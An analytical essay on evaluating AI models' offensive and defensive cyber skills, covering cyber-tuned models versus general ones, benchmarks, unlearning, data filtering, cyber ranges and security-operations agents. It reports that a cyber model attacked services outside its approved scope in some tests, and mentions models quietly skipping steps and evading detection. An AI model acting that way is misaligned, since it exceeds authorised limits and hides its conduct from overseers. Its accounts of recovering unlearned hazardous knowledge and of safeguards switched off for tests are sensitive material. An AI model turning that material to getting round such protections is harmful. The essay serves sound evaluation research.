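Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* names GPT-5.5 as the CyberGym baseline. CyberMaterial gives the same figures but attributes the lower ones to the preview. OpenAI had already trained the preview to refuse less, so if that was the baseline, most of the gain probably reflects greater skill, whereas some of a gain over GPT-5.5 could come from fewer refusals.

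The ExploitGym baseline of almost 26% can't have come from GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default safety filters on, because those filters stopped all its progress in tests by Wang, Schiller and colleagues. Even with the filters off, the model could still have sometimes refused on its own.

The two tests also suggest that the extra training helped more with building exploits than with reproducing known crashes, which is what CyberGym tests. The odds ratio is larger for ExploitGym, so CyberGym scores close to 100% don't fully explain the difference. But some CyberGym tasks may be unsolvable, in which case the odds ratio understates the improvement on CyberGym.

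Scores from different announcements can't be combined. If OpenAI used all 898 ExploitGym tasks, its 25.95% score for GPT-5.5 represents 233 successes. Wang, Schiller and colleagues credited the model with 120 in two hours, so OpenAI must have used different conditions or counted successes differently. In a later announcement, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, lower than the 39.5% reported for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. But according to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperforms GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym. The scores and this claim can both be correct only if the test conditions changed.

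OpenAI says in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that it built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it both to do better at tasks such as finding zero-days and to refuse fewer risky requests. Penligent notes that Sol still beats GPT-5.6-Cyber on some of OpenAI's tests. If that is right, security training did not improve every cyber skill and may have made some worse.

### GPT-6 Cyber

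In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes as a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. Astra was already strong at offensive security tasks, and in Irregular's tests it had succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 long CyScenarioBench scenarios.

The most impressive figures for GPT-6 Cyber are weak evidence of what its extra security training added. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older general model, on the same testing system. But Astra, a newer general model without the extra training, had already solved more than twice as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol. The Linux gain therefore reflects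 both a better general model and security training, and nobody can separate the two effects without a Linux score for Astra.

The ExploitGym comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of security training. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, but both models received security training, so the increase may come mostly from the stronger general model underneath. OpenAI may also have improved the security training between releases.

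A web penetration test allows a direct comparison between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the known flaws (its recall), and Astra found 32%. If the two models ran under the same conditions, the extra training multiplied the odds of finding a flaw by about 1.4.

That is a moderate gain, and even with the extra training the model missed more than half of the flaws. OpenAI reported all of these figures itself, and International Business Times notes that independent verification is still limited.

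### Skill and willingness

On RemoteExploitBench, another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and failed only one, so the test has about 20. Astra, running with the permissions of an access tier called Daybreak Blue, refused them all, so the test did not measure its ability to do them.

The web test may have a milder form of the same problem. If the two models were equally skilled and GPT-6 Cyber pursued every flaw, Astra would have a recall of 32%, compared with GPT-6 Cyber's 40.3%, when it pursued 79% of the flaws (32 / 40.3). Holding back on about a fifth of the flaws could therefore explain the entire difference. Evaluators could check for this by reading the logs, although a quietly skipped step is harder to spot than an outright refusal.

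Software around the model can have the same effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that these are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable 5 receives a request about cybersecurity, a filter usually passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, even though its underlying model is as capable as Mythos 5. Someone who saw only the scores might think that Anthropic had removed the skill.

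Security training can also teach a model to stay within the approved scope. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked services outside that scope in 5.51% of tests, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. Keeping more strictly to the assignment might raise a model's ExploitGym score without making it any better at writing exploits, because ExploitGym gives no credit for a flag captured through an unintended vulnerability. The same restraint could lower its score if any route to the flag counted.

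A developer could isolate skill by comparing the specialised model with a version of the general model trained not to refuse. Anthropic already uses "helpful-only" versions, which have no safeguards, in some of its other safety tests. The GPT-5.5-Cyber preview seems to have been close to such a model. If CyberMaterial is right about the baseline, the comparison with the full version is the best estimate so far of how much security training adds to a leading model's skill.

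### Adding security training to small models

Researchers outside the large companies can't retrain the strongest models, but they can run better-controlled experiments on small open-weight ones. These weaker agents have more to learn, so their gains may not carry over to the strongest models.

Cisco built Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning from Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Cisco trained it further on a large collection of security text, then on worked examples of reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. Cisco reports that the model performs about as well as much larger general models on security benchmarks.

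These benchmarks mostly involve answering questions and classifying text, such as matching a vulnerability's description to the right weakness category. The results show that training in one field can partly make up for a model's small size, but not that the model can carry out attacks. The later stages of training also included mathematics and following instructions, so part of the improvement may have come from better general reasoning. A fair comparison would give the original Llama the same mathematics and instruction training without the security text.

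Other researchers train models on records of agents solving CTF tasks. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) set up 658 tasks in isolated containers, let agents attempt them and kept 486 successful runs. Models trained on these runs improved by up to 11.6 percentage points on three existing CTF benchmarks. The best model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.9% of the benchmark tasks at the first attempt.

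Training on 486 examples seems unlikely to teach a model much security knowledge. It is more likely to teach working skills, such as how to call the tools in the right format, when to read an error message and when to give up on an approach. The model may already have known most of the facts. If so, training on attacks improved its general agentic competence, at least within that scaffold.

*Cyber-Zero* (2025), by the same group, gives some support to this explanation. It creates training data without working tasks. A language model uses a write-up of a solved CTF task to invent a plausible session, writing both the agent's commands and the computer's replies. Some of these replies must be wrong in detail, but training on the sessions still improved scores by up to 13.1 points. However, the gain could also come from the real security knowledge in the write-ups.

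CyberFactory's OpenAegis model, which learned how to work through tasks from a teacher model's successful attempts, raises the same question. Researchers could test this by training another copy of the starting model on the same number of successful runs from ordinary programming tasks, matched for tools and length. If that copy improved nearly as much on CTF tasks, practice at working through tasks would matter more than the security content. They could also ask both copies factual questions about security before and after training to see whether their knowledge had changed.

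### Unlearning

Removing security knowledge from a model also tests the by-product claim. If the model can still attack computers without that knowledge, its ability must come mostly from general competence. However, it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is really gone.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already finished training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who built the WMDP exam, also published an unlearning method called RMU. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. RMU adjusts the model's parameters to make the following quantity as small as possible:

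L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h is the adjusted model's representation of a text at one layer, stored as a list of numbers, and h₀ is the original model's. The hazardous text to forget is x_f, and x_r is ordinary text. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets its length, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the representation of x_f towards a meaningless vector, and the second keeps the representation of x_r as it was.

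The unlearning method RMU reduced the score of Zephyr-7B, a small model, on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Corrected for guessing, the score fell from about 25% to 4%. The average score on a broad general-knowledge exam fell by only one percentage point, but the score on that exam's computer security questions fell much further. RMU therefore also damaged harmless knowledge close to its target.

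In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) later took models treated with RMU and recovered most of the hazardous knowledge by training them on as few as ten unrelated examples. A model can't learn the contents of a security exam from so few unrelated examples, so the knowledge must still have been in its parameters, and RMU had only stopped the model from using it.

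Relearning speed is therefore a useful test. Suppose that a model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks before unlearning and 15% afterwards. The researchers then train it briefly on a few security documents, and its score returns to 38%. If a similar model that had never seen security material reached only 18% after reading the same documents, the first model must have kept most of what it knew. (These numbers are invented.)

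The WMDP results also don't show how unlearning affects an agent. Zephyr-7B was too weak to carry out many attacks even before unlearning, so a lower exam score couldn't show whether the lost facts mattered in practice. An agent that can look things up may also need to remember less than a model taking an exam. To measure the effect on agents, researchers would have to take a model that can already complete hacking tasks and compare its results on both the tasks and the exam before and after unlearning.

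### Filtering the training data

Filtering security material out of the data before training begins should leave less hidden knowledge to recover. The strongest evidence comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The models did poorly on questions about the filtered subject but showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They still did poorly after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text about that subject, far more than it takes to undo unlearning.

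The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in their instructions. A hacking agent with internet access could look up what its developer had left out, if it knew what to search for. Filtering should therefore have more effect in a test without internet access than in a real attack.

Security knowledge is also harder to separate from the rest of the training data than knowledge of biological weapons is. Removing every text about software flaws would also remove much of the material that explains how programs use memory and why programmers check inputs. If the model then did worse at hacking, the cause might be weaker programming skill. A narrower filter, like the one the Beam developer used, preserves more ordinary coding skill, but it leaves in many descriptions of vulnerabilities, and a strong model might work out the attacks from those.

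To measure the effect of filtering security material out of training data, a developer would have to train two models from scratch, one with the material and one with an equal amount of other technical text in its place. That is affordable at 7 billion parameters but very expensive for a leading model. Filtering that works on the small model may also fail on a leading one, because a strong general model might be able to rediscover attacks from first principles.

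### Claude Opus 4.7

At least one developer has tried to selectively reduce a leading model's cyber skills. According to ITPro, Anthropic said when it released Claude Opus 4.7 that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concluded from Anthropic's documents that the model was more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but had similar cyber skills.

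A successful selective reduction would produce this pattern. If general ability can rise while cyber skill stays the same, the two are separable, and the strongest form of the by-product claim is wrong. But the same pattern could appear without any reduction if the general gains were small or came in areas that don't help with hacking, such as writing documents. The statement ITPro quotes describes an experiment, which may not have worked.

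To show that the reduction worked, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained in the same way but without the reduction. The two should score equally in coding, mathematics and long tasks, but Opus 4.7 should score lower in hacking. This comparison would not show whether the model had lost the skill or had only learned not to use it. Briefly retraining the model on security tasks would help to settle that question, as it did for RMU.

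### Controls for each kind of training

Each way of adding or removing security training also changes something else, and researchers can use a second copy of the model to see how much the other change matters.

| What the developer does | What else may change | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on more security text | Total amount of training | A copy trained on as much other technical text |
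| Trains on successful attacks | Skill with the scaffold and with long tasks | A copy trained on successful runs of ordinary coding tasks |
| Trains the model to refuse less | Willingness | A general model trained not to refuse |
| Applies unlearning | Access to knowledge that is still there; related harmless skills | Speed of relearning, against a model that never had the knowledge |
| Filters the training data | Programming knowledge | A model whose filter removed other technical text |

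Ideally, developers would run these comparisons on both a weak and a strong general model. An extra 486 training runs might greatly improve an agent that can barely use a terminal but do nothing for one like Astra. Or security training might help strong models more, because they can plan and code well enough to use what it teaches them. Cisco's results and those of Zhuo and colleagues come from small models, and OpenAI's come from some of the strongest, but comparing their gains can't show which is true because they used different tests.

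## How should the combination be measured?

Tests of single skills and tests of a whole attack can lead to different conclusions about whether extra training has made a model more dangerous. An attack needs many successes in a row, so a model can pass almost every isolated task and still rarely complete an intrusion.

### Reliability over 32 steps

AISI's range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. If an agent must complete all of them and succeeds at each independently with probability p, its chance of finishing is p³². An agent with 98% reliability per step would finish 52% of the time, and one with 95% reliability would finish 19% of the time. A test with 100 isolated tasks could easily fail to detect that three-point difference in per-step reliability.

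Gradual improvement can also look like a sudden jump. If reliability per step rises from 85% to 99%, the chance of finishing the task rises from under 1% to 72%.

Real agents can try again after a mistake. If an agent that is 95% reliable at each step gets a second, independent try, its reliability per step rises to 99.75% (1 − 0.05²), and it finishes all 32 steps 92% of the time. An agent may also find another way through the network. With two separate 32-step routes and no retries, the same agent would complete at least one 35% of the time.

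Retrying corrects slips but doesn't supply missing facts. If half of the 5% failure rate comes from steps that need a fact the agent doesn't know and can't discover, the agent will finish at most 0.975³² of such attacks, or 44%, however often it retries.

Retrying is also risky on a defended network. Suppose an agent succeeds at a step 80% of the time, and each failed try has a 10% chance of alerting defenders, who end the attack. The agent then gets past each step with probability 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.02), or 97.6%, and completes 32 steps 45% of the time. Without defenders, it could retry each step until it succeeded. The Last Ones carries no such risk, so persistence helps an agent more there than it would on a well-guarded network.

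AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview don't quite fit a chain of equally hard steps. AISI reports that the model finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. If the steps were equally hard and the model finished the same share of attempts, the unfinished ones would have averaged about 12. The hardest steps may therefore come later in the range, though seven attempts are too few to be sure.

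### Can one ability make up for another?

Two simple models could describe how security knowledge and general competence combine. In a compensating model, strength in one makes up for weakness in the other, so the average of the two determines success. In a weakest-link model, the lower of the two limits success.

The table shows both models' predictions for two invented agents attempting a task of difficulty 4. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − 4))), where a is the average of the agent's two abilities in one model and the lower of the two in the other.

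| Agent | Security knowledge | General competence | Success if abilities compensate | Success if the weakest sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced agent | 4 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Strong generalist | 2 | 6 | 50% | 12% |
| Strong generalist after security training | 4 | 6 | 73% | 50% |
| Strong generalist after more general training | 2 | 8 | 73% | 12% |

Security training and general training should help the generalist equally if strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other. If the weaker ability limits performance instead, general training won't help the generalist. A developer could test which is true by giving security training to one copy of a generalist agent and general training to another, then comparing their gains on the same attack.

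Real attacks probably include some steps where general competence can make up for missing security knowledge and others where it can't. An agent that doesn't know a tool's options can read the manual, but an agent that needs an undocumented detail of one company's product may have no substitute for knowing it. Evaluators can also turn the first kind of step into the second by disconnecting the internet, because the agent can no longer look things up.

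### From isolated tasks to real systems

Evaluators have built tests at several levels between a single skill and a real target.

| Level | Example | What it adds | What makes it harder to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated task | Irregular's Atomic Challenges | A clear measure of one skill | It leaves out planning over many steps |
| Scenario | CyScenarioBench | Dependencies and choices between routes | Success mixes many skills |
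| Cyber range | The Last Ones, Zero Energy | Control of a whole network | Runs are long, so evaluators can afford few |
| Real system | FrontierCyber | Current software with no planted flaw | Nobody knows the true difficulty beforehand |

The levels aren't strictly ordered by difficulty. An attack on one real database may involve fewer machines than a range but require discovering a flaw that no human has found.

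To build CyScenarioBench, Irregular studies real incidents, works out the decisions the attackers faced and creates new environments around similar decisions. Some of these environments include simulated employees who respond to attempts to deceive them, or recordings of meetings in which someone mentions a password. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't train on them.

Each scenario follows an attack tree, a diagram of the routes to a goal and the conditions each step requires. Suppose an agent needs an administrator's password and can try two ways of getting it, which work 40% and 50% of the time. It then has to use the password on the right machine, which it manages 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting the password is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, and the chance of reaching the goal is 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%.

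A tester could compare that prediction with the success rate in the full scenario. If the agent reached the goal only 30% of the time, something went wrong between the steps. It might have forgotten that it had the password, or used its whole budget on one route. Irregular records such failures, including choosing the wrong branch, following plans that lead nowhere and losing track of the situation, but acknowledges that its measure of how errors build up over time is still coarse.

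Irregular argues that tests of isolated tasks hide these failures and "therefore underestimate operational risk." But hiding these failures would make the tests overestimate risk, because a model that does well on separate tasks but can't link them can do less in an attack than its task scores suggest. The scores would understate the risk only if the agent could recover from failures or find other routes that the separate tasks didn't allow.

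Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes how the company tests models on phones, databases, browsers and other products that people use. Each challenge fixes the system, the agent's starting position and the goal, such as reading a protected file, but not the route. The agent proves that it succeeded with a hidden value it can obtain only by reaching the goal. Most challenges use current versions of the products. Some use older versions with a known vulnerability, and Irregular marks these separately because they test exploitation rather than discovery.

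Since nobody planted a flaw, Irregular has to estimate each challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it. It bases the estimate on features such as how closely people have already examined the code, how strong the code's defences are and how many steps the challenge will probably take. It checks these estimates against what models achieve.

### Two OpenAI models at three levels

The results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice of level matters. The figures come from Irregular.

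| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

The average across the three groups of isolated tasks, weighted equally, rose from 77% to 84%, while success on scenarios more than doubled. Someone who tested only isolated tasks would have seen only the modest improvement.

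Compounding errors explain part of the difference. A model that completes each step 90% of the time will complete a chain of 12 steps 28% of the time, which is close to Sol's result on scenarios. But by the same reasoning, Astra should have completed every scenario that didn't depend on evasion, because it scored 100% on the other two groups of tasks. Astra may still make errors that the isolated tasks are too easy to reveal, or the scenarios may require something those tasks don't test, such as choosing between routes.

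Evasion probably wasn't what limited Sol on most scenarios. If it had been, a model with almost the same evasion score should have done little better. On a network with alert defenders, however, evasion could become the main limit. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which said in March 2026 that models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* similarly found that agents could alter their attack code to get past a machine's defences but still left warning signs. Astra came out after the NCSC made its remark, but its flat evasion score gives little reason to think that it is much quieter.

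FrontierCyber's difficulty bands are an imperfect guide to how hard the challenges are for models. Both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard. Irregular's predictions may have put some challenges in the wrong band, or the bands may contain too few challenges for a reliable ranking. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both attempted the same challenges. Irregular advises against comparing results from different dates, since a vulnerability unknown in June may be public by September.

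### A model that does best on isolated tasks

GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters, performed more unevenly. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it did best on isolated tasks, solving three that required several steps of exploitation, low-level debugging and a change of approach. It solved nothing in CyScenarioBench or FrontierCyber. In the scenarios, it often finished the reconnaissance or an early exploit but couldn't build on that progress.

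GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar technical depth to GLM-5.2 on isolated tasks but did better on scenarios. Irregular concludes that GLM-5.2's techniques are about as sophisticated as those of the other models, and that it mainly lacks sustained execution over long chains of dependent steps. If so, GLM-5.2 has enough security knowledge for many of the attacks it fails to complete, but lacks the general agentic competence to carry them out.

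But Irregular also found GLM-5.2 less reliable than those models, and low reliability at each step could produce the same profile even if the model had no separate difficulty with long attacks. An agent that completes each step 80% of the time finishes a 20-step chain about 1% of the time, while one that completes each step 95% of the time finishes it about 36% of the time. To separate the two explanations, Irregular could test GLM-5.2 on each step of a scenario separately, multiply the success rates and compare the product with its success rate on the whole scenario. If the rate on the whole scenario were lower, the model would have a specific difficulty with linking steps.

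### The Last Ones and the token budget

A long attack also needs a large token budget, and a model that runs out of tokens gets the same result as one that is stuck. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied this problem across seven benchmarks, including 71 of AISI's CTF tasks and the range The Last Ones. Five models attempted the range five times each, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

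An agent's score on the range was the share of the 32 steps it completed. The agents learned whether they had reached the final goal but received no confirmation of progress along the way.

AISI and Irregular had already found that on shorter cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised success by about the same amount. This gain is called log-linear because the score rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the budget. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes more tokens than the last. If each doubling added two steps, an agent that averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens would need five more doublings, or 3.2 billion tokens, to average 32.

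In its own tests of the range, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, so its average of 22 steps is a lower bound on its ability. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in those tests, averaged 16. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

How an evaluator divides the budget also matters. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget across several short runs helped less on software and mathematics benchmarks with a persistent environment than on question-and-answer tests. They left the cyber benchmarks out of that analysis, but the same probably applies to a cyber range, because an agent that starts again loses every machine it had taken over.

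### Zero Energy

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its range with no planted route, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company with three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate, management and research work. An agent receives a machine with attack tools, but no login details, and instructions to recover the stored form of the research administrator's password.

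| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 74% to 100%. Success rate on the simulation no longer distinguishes the two Astra models, but time and cost still do.

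The agents' methods are evidence about whether general competence can replace security knowledge. They had no internet access. AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, describes how the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. An agent that can experiment on a system can discover facts about it that no training text contained. But the agents also used cryptography and detailed knowledge of network protocols and operating systems, so the result doesn't show that a strong generalist could have succeeded without a background in security.

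AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so members of the public would get different results. Nobody was there to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The most important caveat is that a misconfigured router let the agents disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI describes this starting position as "assumed compromise" and plans a version with separate starts outside and inside the network.

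The result therefore mainly shows what the models can do once they have a way in. The chance of a complete attack is the chance of getting in, multiplied by the chance of taking over from there, multiplied by the chance that nobody stops the attack in the meantime. For example, a hypothetical agent that always succeeded at the takeover but got in 30% of the time and avoided being stopped 50% of the time would complete 15% of its attacks. Peter Haigh of the NCSC similarly said that the test doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team.

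### What a failed run reveals

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, and AISI found that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Earlier models had scored low on exams about industrial standards, but this failure revealed almost nothing about Mythos Preview's knowledge of industrial systems. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed both ranges.

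Recording which steps an agent completes shows where it stopped, as it did for Cooling Tower. A tester can also calculate what share of the runs that reach each step get past it. Suppose ten runs reach step 12, four get past it and all four finish. Step 12 is clearly the main obstacle. The later steps may be harder than they look, because four successes in four runs are compatible with a true completion rate as low as 40%.

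Comparing repeated runs can help show why an agent fails. If it lacks a fact that a step requires, every run should stop at that step, whereas careless mistakes should stop runs at different steps. *AgentCyberRange* reports that results varied greatly from run to run, which suggests that missing knowledge wasn't the only problem. It also reports that agents overlooked less visible ways into a system and struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in.

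Varying the token budget gives another clue to why an agent fails. If it still completes more steps as the budget grows, the evaluators may have stopped it too soon. If extra tokens no longer help, it may lack a fact that it can't discover through more attempts. McFadyen and colleagues warn, however, that a turn limit or poor management of the agent's memory can also make progress level off.

Evaluators can use logs to distinguish some of these cases. One agent in Koyalwar's audit named the right technique but then sent requests to the wrong machine, so it did not fail because it didn't know the technique. In FrontierCyber, Irregular also places markers where only a successful intruder would find them. On one phone, it installed an app with a unique name that a web browser has no legitimate way to access. If that name appears in the reasoning of an agent attacking through the browser, the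 agent has probably found a real flaw, even if it never reaches its goal.

Once testers know where an agent stopped, they can start new runs from that point with one thing changed. They might supply a reference text in one set of runs and a larger budget in another. Comparing the two sets would show which change gets more runs past the obstacle, which logs alone can't show.

### One score or a profile?

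A single score, such as a time horizon, is convenient for ranking models and tracking progress over time, but models with the same score can pose different risks. One might write excellent exploits but fail to navigate a network, while another might take over weakly defended networks using only known flaws. A profile can show such differences by reporting isolated skills and complete attacks separately, with the token budget for each.

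OpenAI uses thresholds instead of an average when it decides which safeguards a model needs. Its Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical:

- **Exploits:** without human intervention, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems in real use, and turn them into working exploits.
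- **Complete attacks:** given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from beginning to end.

Testing for the Critical level therefore requires a separate score for each ability. A model could meet the exploit condition without being able to move across a network, or meet the condition for complete attacks without being able to find zero-days in many systems. Averaging the two scores could miss either model. High scores on isolated tasks don't establish either condition, because one covers every step from finding an unknown flaw to producing a working exploit, and the other covers complete attacks.

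OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September 2026, and most of the evidence it described concerned exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but its training data might have included the vulnerabilities in that benchmark, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra found and used two zero-days during the second test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

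This is strong evidence of exploit skill, but it doesn't match the exploit condition exactly. The condition requires the model to work on "many" systems without human intervention, whereas these assessments covered one browser and one operating system and were led by experts. Irregular also found that Astra's success did not extend to fully hardened targets, and neither Astra nor Sol solved an Elite challenge. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

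Zero Energy, which AISI reported three months later, comes closer to the condition for complete attacks because the agents received only a goal and nobody had planted a route. It still falls short of a complete attack on a well-guarded organisation because of the agents' starting position and the lack of human defenders. GPT-6 Cyber's later gains on exploit tests do not narrow that gap.

### When people supply one of the components

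All these tests measure a model working alone, but a human attacker may supply what the model lacks. A security expert could tell GLM-5.2 what to do next when it loses track of the task, and someone with no security knowledge could rely on Astra for almost everything.

Irregular proposes measuring how much a model reduces the knowledge a beginner needs, and distinguishing models that speed up skilled attackers from those that enable people who couldn't have attacked before, but it gives no results. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy. The expert-led assessments of Astra combined people with a model, but they had no comparison group, so they can't show how much each contributed.

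No controlled trial appears to have had people supply general competence while a model supplies security knowledge, or the reverse. A trial of the first kind could recruit programmers with no security training and randomly assign them to work alone or with a model that only answers questions about security. In the second kind, security experts could advise an agent about flaws and techniques but not plan the attack, write code or issue commands.

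One likely reason nobody has done this is the amount of skilled work it would take. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 30%, a trial would need about 62 people in each group. If each person spent 20 hours on a range like The Last Ones, the two groups would need almost 2,500 hours. Shorter tasks would take less time, but they would leave out much of the planning and recovery that a long attack requires. Giving partial credit for each completed step would be a better way to reduce the number of people needed, because the trial could detect that a model helps beginners reach step 15 instead of step 5, even if none of them finishes.

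## Does the same division hold for defensive work?

Defending a network also takes security knowledge and general agentic competence. It often takes facts about the particular organisation too, such as which server makes the backups or which staff work at night. A model can't learn most of those facts from public text.

Much defensive work happens in a security operations centre, where a team watches a network for signs of attack. Its analysts triage alerts, deciding which automatic warnings need investigation. They also read threat intelligence (reports on attackers and their methods), analyse malware to find out what it does, and respond to incidents by tracing what an intruder did and undoing it.

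### How defence differs from attack

An attacking agent can usually confirm that it has succeeded, because it has the flag or controls the machine. An agent that closes an alert gets no such confirmation, and if it has dismissed a real attack, the mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

The evidence is often incomplete too. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web server log that shows a request for the system's password file and a success code in reply. This doesn't prove that the server ran the command or returned the file. To find out, an analyst has to combine the log with the operating system's records and the network traffic.

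Local context matters because many alerts are "benign triggers", as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, call them. The detection rule correctly spots a suspicious pattern, but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. Suppose that a rule fires 1,000 times a month when servers send large files abroad, and that 10 of the transfers are thefts. An analyst with a list of approved backups might clear 950 of the 990 harmless alerts, which raises the share of thefts among the rest from 1% to 20%. A more skilled analyst without the list would still have 1,000 alerts to investigate. (These numbers are invented.)

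Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave agents one alert at a time, leaving them to search for the evidence. The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with the same model, and each missed at least 40.4% of the 225 alerts caused by attacks. Agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers then built AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third decides. AIDA missed 3.1% of those attack alerts, although it sent more alerts to human analysts.

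The model's stored knowledge was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from how the agents gathered and checked evidence. But the test was easier than it looks, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Anyone who noticed this, even knowing nothing about the organisation, could have escalated every alert from those two rules, dismissed the rest and missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts.

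### Malware and threat intelligence

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests two defensive skills with multiple-choice questions. For malware analysis, a model reads a log of what a malicious program did when it ran on an isolated Windows machine and answers questions such as which action shows that the program injected code into another process. The threat-intelligence questions concern 45 published reports, and some require inferences, such as identifying an attacker that the report doesn't name.

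| Test | Questions | Models' scores | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis | 609 | 23–34% | 0.6% |
| Threat intelligence | 588 | 43–53% | 1.7% |

A question can have several right answers, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and nothing else, so the scores understate the models' understanding. A model that judged each of nine options correctly 88% of the time, independently, would get 0.88⁹, or 32%, of the questions right. But 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that selected nothing would judge about 74% of the malware options correctly.

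Larger and newer models did better, but models that reason at length before answering did not show the large gains they had made in coding and mathematics. Deason and colleagues suggest that models may need training on security data and worked examples of security reasoning, but they did not test this. In *DefenderBench*, Zhang, Côté and colleagues (2025) found something similar across a mixture of security tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 81.65 without extended thinking and 78.40 with it.

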